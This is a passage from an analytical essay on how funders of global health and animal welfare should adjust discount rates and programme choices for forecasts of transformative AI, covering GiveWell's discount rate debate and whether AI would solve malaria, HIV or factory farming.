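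The table also shows why a median is a poor planning date. Someone with a median of 2031 should think there is about a one-in-eight chance of a transition within a year and a one-in-four chance of none by 2036. A foundation that plans only for 2031 ignores both possibilities. The mistake is worse when the date isn't even a median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that as the group's expected date. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

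### When the rate changes from year to year

Economists like a constant rate because it makes the algebra easy. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), for example, assumes a constant risk of extinction and includes it directly in the discount rate. But a constant rate always makes the first year the most likely year of arrival, which few people mean when they say "about five years". With a five-year median, the probabilities for the first five years are 12.9%, 11.3%, 9.8%, 8.5% and 7.4%.

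Suppose they mean something more like 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. These also add up to 50%, so the median is the same, but the chance of a transition in the first two years is 7% instead of 24%. By the fifth year the hazard rate is 26%, because 18 of the remaining 68 percentage points fall in that year. With a peaked distribution like this one, benefits that arrive in the next two years are safer than the formula implies, and the hazard rate climbs steeply afterwards.

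A funder can avoid guessing how the probability is distributed over time when a forecast gives more than a median. The funder divides the probability that AGI arrives between two dates by the probability that it has not arrived by the first date, then converts the result to a compound yearly rate. Adjusted for the one-in-five chance of no AGI this century, the panel's answers give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The yearly probability is therefore about 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050 and 2.7% from then until 2065.

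The Metaculus forecast instead implies a falling annual probability, from about 15% a year up to 2030 to about 11% a year in the six years after. The rate can fall because reaching 2031 without AGI would be evidence that AGI is harder to build than it looked. Christiano's figures imply a steep rise. He puts the risk of takeover at 10% in the first year and 50% over three years, which implies an average of about 25% in each of the second and third years. The comparison is loose because the three-year figure assumes that the laboratories fail to act.

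A funder who finds two conflicting forecasts equally credible should average their probabilities, not their dates. Suppose one forecaster's median for a milestone is two years away and another's is 24. Averaging the dates gives 13 years and a hazard rate of 5.2% a year, which is far from what either forecaster believes. Averaging the probabilities gives a 16% chance in the first year and even odds within about five and a half years. If ten years pass without a transition, the annual rate drops to about 4%, because the slower forecaster was probably right.

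Giving each view of AI a probability is also the best protection against relying on one confident person's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, but a funder can give each view a probability instead. Even very well-informed forecasters can be badly surprised. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which the most aggressive of their own models had given less than a 4% chance three months earlier. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it presumes that superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence doesn't come.

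### Four dates that people confuse

Any forecast of transformative AI has to refer to one of four dates: when the capability exists, when people deploy it, when the economy changes, or when the change reaches people suffering present-day harms. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory builds an AGI in 2030. Most firms might start using it by 2032, once it is cheap and reliable enough. Output and wages might look very different by 2036. A maize farmer in Malawi might notice in 2042, when a new vaccine reaches the local clinic or the price of fertiliser collapses.

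Hassabis is forecasting the first. The expert panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale at a tolerable price, which puts its forecast between the first and the second. Transformative AI belongs to the third because it is defined by its effects. The fourth is usually the one that matters for malaria or deworming, but hardly anyone forecasts it.

The gaps could be long. The median Metaculus forecasts for five years after AGI are economic growth of 7.4% a year and 6.5% of people in extreme poverty. Only 35 people had answered each question, so the figures deserve little weight, but these forecasters evidently don't expect AGI to end poverty quickly. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079. 80,000 Hours finds this puzzling, since an occupation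 is a bundle of tasks. The respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people would keep anyway, or they may have answered carelessly.

Using the wrong date can greatly distort the hazard rate. For a funder deciding at the end of 2026, a median of 2030 implies a hazard rate of about 16% a year, while a median of 2042 implies about 4%. Even 4% is too high for the early years if the farmer can't feel any effect until long after the laboratory succeeds.

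A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* objected that the poorest countries might feel little effect for years after transformative AI arrives. The post's author had implicitly assumed that the world would move quickly to collapse or to growth of at least 20% a year, and agreed that the objection weakened the conclusion. Another commenter doubted that the delay would be long enough to matter much. Who is right depends on bottlenecks such as drug trials and delivery, which vary by harm.

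But these delays apply only to benefits. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would reach the farmer at the same time as the engineers. A funder therefore needs at least two hazard rates, one for catastrophe and one for the arrival of benefits, and the first could easily be higher than the second for the next few years.

### What interest rates can add

Financial markets offer a check on these forecasters, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, while people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher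 rates to attract savings. Growiec and Prettner add that parents who may die can still save for their children, but extinction removes that motive too.

In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate they expect, and the yearly risk of extinction. With 1% for impatience, 2% for growth and no extinction risk, the rate is about 3%. A 10% chance that growth will be 30% next year raises the one-year rate to about 5.3%, while a 10% chance of extinction raises it to about 14.5%. Extinction has the larger effect because it would make an extra dollar worthless, whereas people made rich by growth would still get some value from it.

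Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to be followed by higher growth over the next ten to twenty years. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. Share prices are a worse guide, because fast growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, and the risk of extinction lowers prices.

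Real rates did not rise in the two years after the paper appeared. Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded about 2.4% in November 2023 and under 2% in November 2025, close to their level in the mid-2000s. So bond prices at the end of 2025 showed little sign that investors expected explosive growth or extinction within a decade. A funder can repeat this check with today's yields.

One objection is that investors may not have thought carefully about AI. Chow and colleagues assume that markets use information efficiently, but few traders have much experience judging when a technology will transform the world. Someone who correctly predicts extinction also cannot collect the winnings, though they could borrow money and spend it first. The objection is weaker for forecasts of rapid growth, because an investor who foresaw a boom could profit by betting against long-term bonds.

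It is also unclear who would get the new wealth. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down even if the economy were about to boom. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, and over a few years the relationship between rates and growth can reverse, since high rates slow growth. The historical data come from times of ordinary growth, so they provide only weak support for predictions about growth of 30% a year.

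Even if the method works, it measures expectations about the third date. Low real interest rates are a reason to lower the probability of explosive growth within ten years. They are much weaker evidence against AGI in a laboratory by 2030, because investors could expect AGI by then and still think the economy will take decades to change.

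## Discounting benefits that would arrive after the transition

A funder can use a hazard rate to estimate how much of a programme's benefit is likely to arrive before AI changes the conditions the programme depends on. The funder needs to assess the rest separately, because the transition may eliminate it, reduce it or increase it.

Let N be the total benefit a programme would deliver if no transition ever came, and S the part that a funder can expect before the transition. The retained share, f, is the fraction of the later benefit that remains afterwards. The programme's value is then

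V = S + f(N − S)

To find S, multiply each year's benefit by the chance that the transition has not come by then, and add up the results.

### A fast programme against a slow one

Suppose two programmes cost the same. The fast one gives 5 units of benefit at once. The slow one gives 1 unit at the end of each year for 20 years, so its N is 20. If nothing disrupts the world, the slow programme is four times as good.

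Suppose that the transition eliminates all benefits due after it (f = 0), and that the hazard rate is constant and set by the median. If the median is 24 years away, the first year's unit has a 97% chance of arriving and the last has a 56% chance, so the slow programme is worth 15.0 in total. With a median of five years, the last unit has a 6% chance and the total is 6.3. With a median of two years, the total is 2.4, less than half of what the fast programme gives. The two programmes tie at a median of just under four years.

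The retained share changes these results a great deal:

| Years to the median | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20 | 26.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 11.2 | 20 | 28.8 |

Even with a median AGI timeline of two years, the slow programme beats the fast one if f, the share of the later benefit that remains after the transition, is above about 0.15. A foundation that expects AGI very soon can therefore still fund deworming without contradicting itself, as long as it thinks f is above that threshold. The value of f depends on which norms, markets and institutions outlast the transition.

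If f is 1, the timeline makes no difference. If f is above 1, an earlier transition makes the slow programme more valuable. So two people who disagree about whether short timelines weaken the case for a law against cages may agree about when the transition will happen but disagree about whether f is below or above 1 for such a law.

The retained share, f, is an average over possible futures. A campaigner who gives the cage law a 30% chance of carrying over intact and a 70% chance of becoming irrelevant should use 0.3. The average also includes catastrophe, so if there is a 10% chance that the transition kills everyone, and half the benefit remains otherwise, f is 0.45.

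The example overstates the value of both programmes because it ignores the delay before their benefits begin. Malaria drugs take time to reach children, and with a two-year median there is a 16% chance that the transition comes within six months. If it did, and f were 0, the drugs would be wasted, so their expected value is about 4.2 units rather than 5. Deworming has a much longer delay, because a treated child may not earn a wage for another ten years. If the slow programme's 20 payments start ten years later, its value at f = 0 drops from 15.0 to 11.2 with the longest median, from 6.3 to 1.6 with the five-year median, and from 2.4 to less than 0.1 with the two-year median.

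### Averaging values, not dates

Few funders are sure of one median. Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 25% chance that the forecaster who says two years is right, a 50% chance for the one who says five, and a 25% chance for the one who says 24. With f = 0, the slow programme is worth 2.4, 6.3 or 15.0 respectively, and the weighted average is 7.5.

Averaging the forecasts before calculating the slow programme's value gives the wrong answer, because value doesn't rise in proportion to the date. Averaging the medians gives nine years and a value of 9.8, which is about 30% too high. Averaging the three hazard rates gives 14.5% a year and a value of 5.6, which is about 25% too low. Moving the median from two years to five adds about 1.3 units of value for each extra year, while moving it from five to 24 adds less than half a unit for each. The slowest forecast therefore raises the average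 date much more than it raises the average value.

When nobody knows the right discount rate, the effective rate falls as the delay grows, a point economists associate with Martin Weitzman. Joshi, who reviewed GiveWell's discount rate on behalf of the charity-research group SoGive, explains it with a rate that might be either 3% or 5%. €1,000 due in twenty years is worth €554 today at 3% and €377 at 5%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is €465, which corresponds to a rate of 3.9%, slightly below the midpoint of 4%. Over a century the corresponding rate falls to about 3.6%, because the payment is worth so little at 5% that the average depends mostly on its value at 3%.

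The correction is small for ordinary discount rates, and Joshi would lower GiveWell's by only 0.1 percentage points. It is larger for AI because the forecasts differ so much. With estimates from the foundation's three forecasters, the hazard rate falls from 14.5% in the first year to 4.9% in the twentieth.

*GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to the forum post on GiveWell's timelines, makes the same complaint. It proposes using a probability distribution over discount rates instead of a single rate. This would matter most for deworming, whose benefits are spread over decades of earnings.

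The retained share, f, may also depend on when the transition comes. Governments and labour markets would have less time to adapt to an upheaval in 2028 than to one in 2050, so less of the benefit might remain. Suppose two cases are equally likely: a median of two years to the transition with f = 0.1, and a median of 24 years with f = 0.6. The slow programme is worth 4.2 in the first case and 18.0 in the second, or 11.1 on average. A funder who used the average f of 0.35 in both cases would get 12.7. That is too high because most of the benefit that depends on f is in the early-transition case, where f is low.

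### When a higher discount rate is enough

Many funders already use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down later benefits, and would rather adjust it than add a new formula. They can do this if f is 0 and the hazard rate is constant, because the chance that a benefit arrives then shrinks by the same percentage each year, as it would under a discount rate.

Mintz-Woo defends this kind of discounting for events that would transform the world so much that a policy no longer made any difference. The event must meet two conditions. It has to come from outside the model that the analyst is using to compare policies, and the world after it has to be equally good or bad whichever policy was chosen. Suppose there is a probability p that such an event will happen before a policy's benefit is due, and that the world would then have value u. If policies A and B are otherwise worth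 a and b, then

value of A = (1 − p)a + pu

value of B = (1 − p)b + pu

difference = (1 − p)(a − b)

The value u drops out, so the analyst can compare the policies without deciding how good or bad the transformed world would be. This is convenient because philosophers disagree about what number, if any, to put on human extinction.

Parfit objected that a discount rate misrepresents our moral view, since it makes remote harms look less important when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that a present value is only a weight used in a decision. Someone who treats a fair coin toss for £10 as worth £5 doesn't believe the coin will pay £5. Broome would prefer to list every scenario with its own probability and value, so that nobody mistakes a lower weight for unlikely harms for indifference to them. Mintz-Woo accepts that this would be ideal but thinks it is often impractical, and that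 analysts can remember what the rate represents.

Broome's approach is safer for AI because the second condition often fails. For example, if the cage law might still protect hens after the transition, the world after the transition would not be equally good with and without the law. With a five-year median, a benefit due in twenty years counts for 6% of its face value if f is 0. If f is 0.3, it counts for 34%, and it never falls below 30% however long the delay. A constant discount rate would instead shrink the benefit towards zero. A foundation that allows for AI by raising a single discount rate for all its programmes will therefore undervalue those whose effects would last beyond the transition.

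The first condition fails for grants meant to make AI safer, since they are supposed to change the probability of the event itself.

Mintz-Woo also estimated a discount rate for climate policy of 0.12% a year, but that figure depends heavily on the AI forecast behind it. Extinction from causes other than climate contributes 0.1% a year, or roughly a 10% chance by 2100. The possibility that people leave Earth contributes 0.01%, and so does the possibility that they stay but climate policy no longer affects them, for example because they live under domes. Surveys at the time put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050, but Mintz-Woo gave AI scenarios a negligible probability because people had been predicting AI "within 15-25 years" for decades. That was a fair criticism of the record in 2019. Forecasters have since tended to underestimate AI, and under Mintz-Woo's own principle,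 a higher probability of AI scenarios means a higher rate.

### What happens to the value of extra income

The transition may also change how much good a benefit does for the person who receives it. An extra $100 a year matters less to someone who has become rich. Economists express this with a rule named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for extra consumption and g is the yearly growth in people's consumption. The term δ covers any preference for earlier welfare, and often also the risk that the benefit never arrives. The term η (eta) measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to about a third if η is 1.59, the figure in a rough internal document by GiveWell (2020). With GiveWell's other assumptions of 3% growth and 1.4% for risk, Joshi calculates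 a discount rate of 6.2%.

If an AI boom made consumption grow by 20% a year, the discount rate r would rise to about 33%. Ten years of such growth would make people about six times as rich, and an extra dollar would then do about a twentieth as much good as it does now.

But that is the value of a fixed number of dollars. Deworming is supposed to make people healthier and more productive, so its benefit may be closer to a fixed percentage of their earnings. A 1% raise becomes more dollars as wages grow, which offsets some or all of the fall in each dollar's value. The growth term is then (η − 1)g instead of ηg. If η is 1, getting richer doesn't reduce the value of a 1% raise.

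The same reasoning can help a funder choose f. Suppose the transition makes deworming's recipients five times as rich. If treatment still earns them the same number of extra dollars, f is 0.2 when η is 1 and 0.08 when η is 1.59. If it still earns them the same percentage, f is 1 or 0.39 for those values of η. With a five-year median, the slow programme could then be worth from 7.4 to 20 units. But an AI economy might not pay healthier workers more at all, in which case f is 0 however rich they become. If the boom never reaches them but their jobs and wages continue, an extra dollar keeps its full value.

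A funder can easily count the boom twice by setting f low because recipients will be rich and also putting 20% growth into the Ramsey rule. To avoid this, the funder can use ordinary growth for the years before the transition and let f cover everything afterwards.

### What happens to the value of a saved life

As societies grow richer, extra consumption quickly loses value while extra years of life keep theirs, so people spend a larger share of their income on health. Bostrom (2026) cites economic work by Hall and Jones on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. AI might also make lives longer. A commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* pointed out that a child saved today could gain much more than a normal lifespan, and the post's author agreed.

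Bostrom considers when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Medicine developed with superintelligence might keep everyone's annual risk of death at around 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

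We can apply these numbers to a child whom preventive drugs save from malaria. Suppose the child would ordinarily live another 60 years and the transition comes in ten. For illustration, suppose the transition has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a 75% chance of leaving the child with a normal lifespan, and a 5% chance of bringing treatments that let the child expect 1,400 more years. The child can then expect about 117 more years, roughly twice the ordinary 60. Ten of those years come before the transition, and f for the rest is about 2.1. If there is no chance of a very long life and the chance of a normal lifespan is 80% instead, the child can expect 50 more years and f is 0.8.

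More than half of the 117 years come from that 5% chance, and nobody has good evidence for a figure of this kind.

 

How much a funder values those distant years also matters. At a pure time preference of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth only about a sixth more than 60. People also seem to value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. A cautious funder might therefore reduce the value of saving lives only by the chance of catastrophe, as the commenter suggested, and treat the possibility of very long lives as a reason not to reduce it further.

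Bostrom's conclusions about timing are just as sensitive to discounting. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 1% of its level each year. Without discounting, launching immediately is best for existing people. With a 3% discount rate, launching after 29 years is best for them, because the centuries of life they might gain count for much less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again best.

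Present-day deaths are a large part of the case for building superintelligence quickly. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, so on a simple count of lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and longtermists, who count them, would accept much longer delays.

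### The dispute over GiveWell's 4%

GiveWell's discount rate has been the main practical test of these ideas. The 2020 document adds three components to reach 4% a year:

- 1.7% because recipients will be richer later, so further gains will be worth less to them;
- 0.9% for benefits that GiveWell doesn't model, such as less stress and better nutrition, which probably compound over time;
- 1.4% for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy prevents the benefit.

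The last figure was a judgement by the lead researcher, James Snowden. Caitlin McGugan, a colleague who looked at it independently, preferred a total of 6% but thought 4% reasonable. The rate applies to income, and according to the document, GiveWell does not discount deaths averted.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that GiveWell's 1.4% allowance for upheavals is too low for anyone who takes AI forecasts seriously. The faster of the paper's two forecasts, at 3.8% a year, exceeds that whole allowance by 2.4 points. The author rounded the difference up to 3 points to leave room for other upheavals, which raises the discount rate to 7% and reduces the estimated value of deworming charities by 45–46%. The slower forecast suggests a rate of about 5%, which reduces the estimated value by 19%.

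Joshi ran a similar test on GiveWell's model and included other programmes:

| Programme | Change at 5% | Change at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (four charities) | −17% to −19% | −64% to −68% |
| Bednets | −5% | −14% |
| Preventive malaria drugs | −3% | −9% |
| Cash transfers | −2% | −11% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the deworming and malaria-drug figures are relative to cash transfers, which also lose value. But there is a clear pattern of later benefits losing more value. The benefit of deworming is roughly equivalent to a single payment twenty years after treatment, while most of the benefit of malaria drugs comes from lives saved within a season.

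That makes it possible to update the estimate for current forecasts. If the median date at which AI changes recipients' lives is five years away, a payment due in twenty years keeps one-sixteenth of its value when f is 0 and just over half when f is 0.5.

Besides the likely lag before AI changes the poorest countries, GiveWell could defend its 1.4% allowance by arguing that some of a benefit's value would survive the transition. If a share f survives, the transition reduces the benefit's value by roughly h(1 − f) a year for the first few years, where h is the hazard rate. With a 24-year median, h is 2.8%, so an f of 0.5 would reduce this to 1.4%, leaving none of the allowance for wars or pandemics. With a five-year median, f would have to be nearly 0.9. So 1.4% is defensible for someone with long timelines, but someone with short timelines has to believe that deworming's benefits would survive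 the transition almost intact.

In 2023 GiveWell commissioned a review of the rate from Rethink Priorities, a research group, which interviewed 15 experts and stakeholders. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommends 4.3%, mainly because the group expects recipients' consumption to grow by 3.3% a year instead of 3%. The group also found that GiveWell uses η = 1 to value income gains but 1.59 to discount them. Using 1 for both would remove the allowance for growing wealth and lower the rate to 2.3%. This 2-point drop is nearly as large as the increase from the forum post's AI adjustment.

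Rethink Priorities tentatively kept the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty, with low confidence. One reason was that organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, put existential risk at between 0.1% and 2.3% a year. This is weak support where AI is concerned, because existential risk covers only disasters, and a transition that made everyone rich could also cancel the benefit of deworming. Joshi's alternative estimate of 2.3% also leaves out that possibility. It includes 1% for pandemics and 0.5% each for nuclear weapons and other conflicts, but only 0.1% for AI, which is the yearly equivalent of a 10% chance of extinction this century.

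The reviewers also disagree about how to discount health. The usual practice is to discount health and income at the same rate, but Rethink Priorities agrees with economists who would discount health less, and would apply only the temporal-uncertainty component to it. Joshi thinks GiveWell has applied that component inconsistently across outcomes. A catastrophe that ended a dewormed child's career would, after all, probably also cut short the life of a child saved from malaria.

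The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the review in January 2026. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports broad support for giving no weight to pure time preference, and disagreement over η and health. It also notes that GiveWell's discount rate is not directly comparable with other organisations' rates, because GiveWell applies its 4% to percentage gains in consumption. With 3% growth, that is equivalent to more than 7% on gains of a fixed number of dollars (1.04 × 1.03 = 1.0712). The World Bank's 10–12%, which Joshi cites, is therefore closer to GiveWell's rate than it looks.

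*Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supports moving from 4% to 4.3% but stresses that the inputs are enormously uncertain. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) finds both rates reasonable and sees little point in choosing between them, since the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least 0.3 percentage points. Both evaluators took 4% as GiveWell's current rate. If f is 0, a five-year median for the transition adds about 13 percentage points to the discount rate, more than forty times the difference between 4% and 4.3%.

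### Spreading a fixed sum over time

A funder also has to decide when to spend. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* points to a model, published on the same forum in July 2022, that calculates the best yearly spending on fast and slow programmes for someone who cares about global health or animal welfare. The funder starts with a sum of money, M, which earns interest at rate i. If x is yearly spending on fast programmes and y is yearly spending on slow ones, then

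change in M = iM − x − y

Fast spending produces a benefit only in the year it happens. Slow spending adds to a stock, B, which goes on producing benefits but wears away at a rate λ (lambda):

change in B = (benefit bought by y) − λB

Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, because a funder pays for the best opportunities first. The model multiplies each year's benefits by the chance that AGI has not arrived and applies an ordinary discount rate for other risks. It then finds the values of x and y that give the highest total. It also includes some probability that the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything left on fast programmes.

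In the main example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Investments earn 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The best fast programme does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but a quarter as much in the long run. These are the same proportions as in the 5-unit and 20-unit programmes above. The best plan includes some fast spending even on these fairly long timelines, partly because the funder has already funded the best slow opportunities. If the chance of AGI is instead 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, the best plan shifts further towards fast programmes.

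The direction of that shift follows almost directly from the assumption that slow programmes achieve nothing after AGI (f = 0). Its size depends on inputs that nobody knows well. The creator of the model offered it as an illustration and warned against basing decisions on it. The model is most useful for showing that a funder rarely has to choose only one kind of programme, because diminishing returns make a mixture best for most forecasts.

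Some readers found the idea close to parody. They argued that if a funder really believed AGI was a year away, it would be strange to spend everything on pain relief instead of trying to influence what was about to happen. This means they think AI work outweighs fast programmes, which may be true for a funder who can give to anything. But a foundation that can spend only on global health still has to choose between malaria drugs and deworming.

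The warning is harder to rely on. The funder would have to recognise it, even though forecasters have disagreed by decades about when AGI will come, and then spend a large sum effectively within twelve months. Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its grants now partly because charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions. A foundation that wants the option of spending everything on fast programmes in an emergency would have to start building them up years before any warning.

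## Testing whether advanced AI would end the harm or make it irrelevant

A funder who sets the retained share, f, near zero needs a reason to think that little of a programme's later benefit would remain after the transition. People usually give one of three reasons. The first is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, will solve the problem the programme addresses. The second is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, including the people the programme helped. The third is that AI will change the world so much that plans made now will be useless, so it is better to save money and wait.

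If any of these three claims is true, AI makes work on present harms less valuable. The claim that work on AI matters more than everything else is separate, and someone could accept it while rejecting all three.

### "Aligned AI will solve it"

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei 2024) gives one of the most detailed versions of this argument. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR happen about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, so Amodei thinks a huge supply of equally talented AIs could make them at least ten times as often. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He doubts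 that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because cells grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Amodei thinks clinical trials, which seem like an obstacle, are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

Amodei at least describes how AI would produce the cures and what would slow it down. Many people who say that "AI will solve factory farming" do neither. A funder who hears this should ask what the AI would invent, who would pay for it, who would have to permit it, whether people would use it, and whether anyone would use AI to stop it. These questions make up a rough test of whether AI could solve a problem:

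| | Malaria | HIV treatment | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI could help a great deal | Good drugs exist, but a cure would help | AI could help a great deal |
| Economics | Patients can pay little | Many patients depend on donors | AI may make all meat cheaper |
| Law and politics | Governments must approve new tools | The main obstacle since the aid cuts | Slow approval, and bans in some places |
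| Culture | Some people distrust vaccines | Stigma keeps some people from clinics | Many people distrust meat grown from cells |
| Opponents who gain from AI | Hardly any | Politicians who want to cut aid | Much of the meat industry |

AI alone is less likely to solve a problem that needs progress in several rows, especially if success in one row makes success in the others little more likely.

### Malaria and HIV

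Malaria is a promising case for AI. It is hard to eradicate because people catch it repeatedly and need treatment each time. Amodei suggests a vaccine that people need only once, or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes. Altered mosquitoes can be released through one or a few central actions, whereas preventive drugs have to reach millions of children every year. Also, no industry profits from malaria or would use AI to prolong it.

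Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and only with a huge effort from governments and philanthropists. If such an AI arrived at the end of 2028 and annual malaria deaths then fell steadily to half their present level over five years, malaria would still kill about 3.5 million people from 2027 through 2033.

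In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring diseases whose patients can pay, unless funders or governments change the incentives. Neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending.

So AI reduces the value of some malaria work much more than the rest. A human-led search for a drug that would be ready in fifteen years could easily be wasted. This season's preventive drugs keep nearly all their value. The nurses, cold storage and supply routes that a new vaccine would need might become more valuable, in which case f is above 1.

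HIV is harder for AI to solve because inventing treatments is no longer the main problem. Daily drugs already let people with HIV live for decades, but the United States has cut much of the money and many of the services that brought those drugs to patients in poor countries. According to one projection, the American aid cuts will lead to 14 million additional deaths between 2025 and 2030, counting all causes of death. A better drug would not by itself restore the funding, because the cuts were not made over doubts about whether the drugs worked.

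The best reply is that an invention can make the political problem smaller. If AI found a cure that patients needed only once, donors could pay for a single campaign instead of a lifetime of pills, and a later government would have less to cancel. This is a good reason to expect less benefit from HIV programmes planned for the 2040s, but someone who loses treatment this year may die before the cure exists.

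### Factory farming

The dispute over factory farming mostly concerns cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without raising an animal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal work, whether the aim was just to make conditions more tolerable for ten years until AI solved the problem. According to *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, Bollard replied that technology might make farming even more intensive, and that even excellent substitutes would face cultural and political barriers. Bollard has also written, for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), that the world already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to.

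*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a forum post from March 2026, reviews the obstacles. AI seems well suited to the remaining science, such as growing whole cuts instead of mince, but manufacturing is harder. At current productivity, replacing 0.3% of the world's 2030 meat production would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's capacity for growing cells. The world eats about a million tons of meat a day, according to *Strategic considerations from AI and alternative proteins*.

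The product then needs approval country by country. At a conference in 2026, most panellists chose fast-track approval over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a massive fall in the cost of the liquid that feeds the cells. Seven American states, Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat or restricted its sale, largely under pressure from farm lobbies, which will have more reason to fight the product if it gets better.

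To show how quickly the odds fall, the post gives each step an invented probability: 95% that AI solves the science, 85% that manufacturing becomes affordable, 50% that regulators speed up, 40% that political opposition eases and 70% that consumers accept the product. Multiplying these gives 11%.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is probably wrong. For example, cheap, popular cultivated meat would give politicians a reason to lift a ban. Supporters would also get more than one attempt, since a ban that passes in 2030 might not last until 2045. But even if the steps are strongly correlated, the chance that they all succeed can't exceed the probability of the least likely step, which is 40% on these numbers.

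*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* estimates that, if humans as we know them still exist, there is an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and a 40% chance that it then becomes the majority of meat production, or 32% overall. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts the 80% but puts the chance that cultivated meat then displaces factory farms at 70%, or 56% overall. Much of the difference comes from expectations about what consumers would choose if both products were cheap. The advances in robotics and biology that make cultivated meat affordable would also cut the cost of raising chickens. If a rich person could eat ordinary meat for a year for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25, price would hardly matter. Only 13% of today's consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat.

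Optimists reply, plausibly, that cultivated meat could scale up quickly because AI could go straight to an efficient production process without years of gradual improvement. Investors who had grown rich from AI could pay for factories as soon as they saw a working design, and companies could build hundreds at the same time. On this view, production could match demand within a couple of years of the design. Some sceptics concede that factory capacity isn't the main obstacle. And if cultivated meat became far cheaper than chicken, eating habits might change faster than surveys suggest.

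A more radical objection is that these analyses assume that only the technology changes. One commenter on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* argued that superintelligence would probably follow AGI quickly, and that it makes little sense to forecast how food regulators would behave in a world with nearly 100% unemployment. The author agreed that most of the post's conclusions would fail if superintelligence came soon after AGI, but thought that laws and tastes might persist for a while. Some people in AI safety are almost certain that factory farming will end, partly because they expect few biological humans to remain. A funder who thinks that future is likely should set f low for nearly everything, including most work on human health.

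#### Whether opponents gain too

*How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* notes that animal campaigners could use AI to choose targets and draft laws, and that the meat industry could use the same tools with more money behind them. Companies might fit barns with sensors and then argue that hens no longer need to leave their cages. If the sensors also raised profits, they would make farms harder to displace while slightly improving the hens' welfare.

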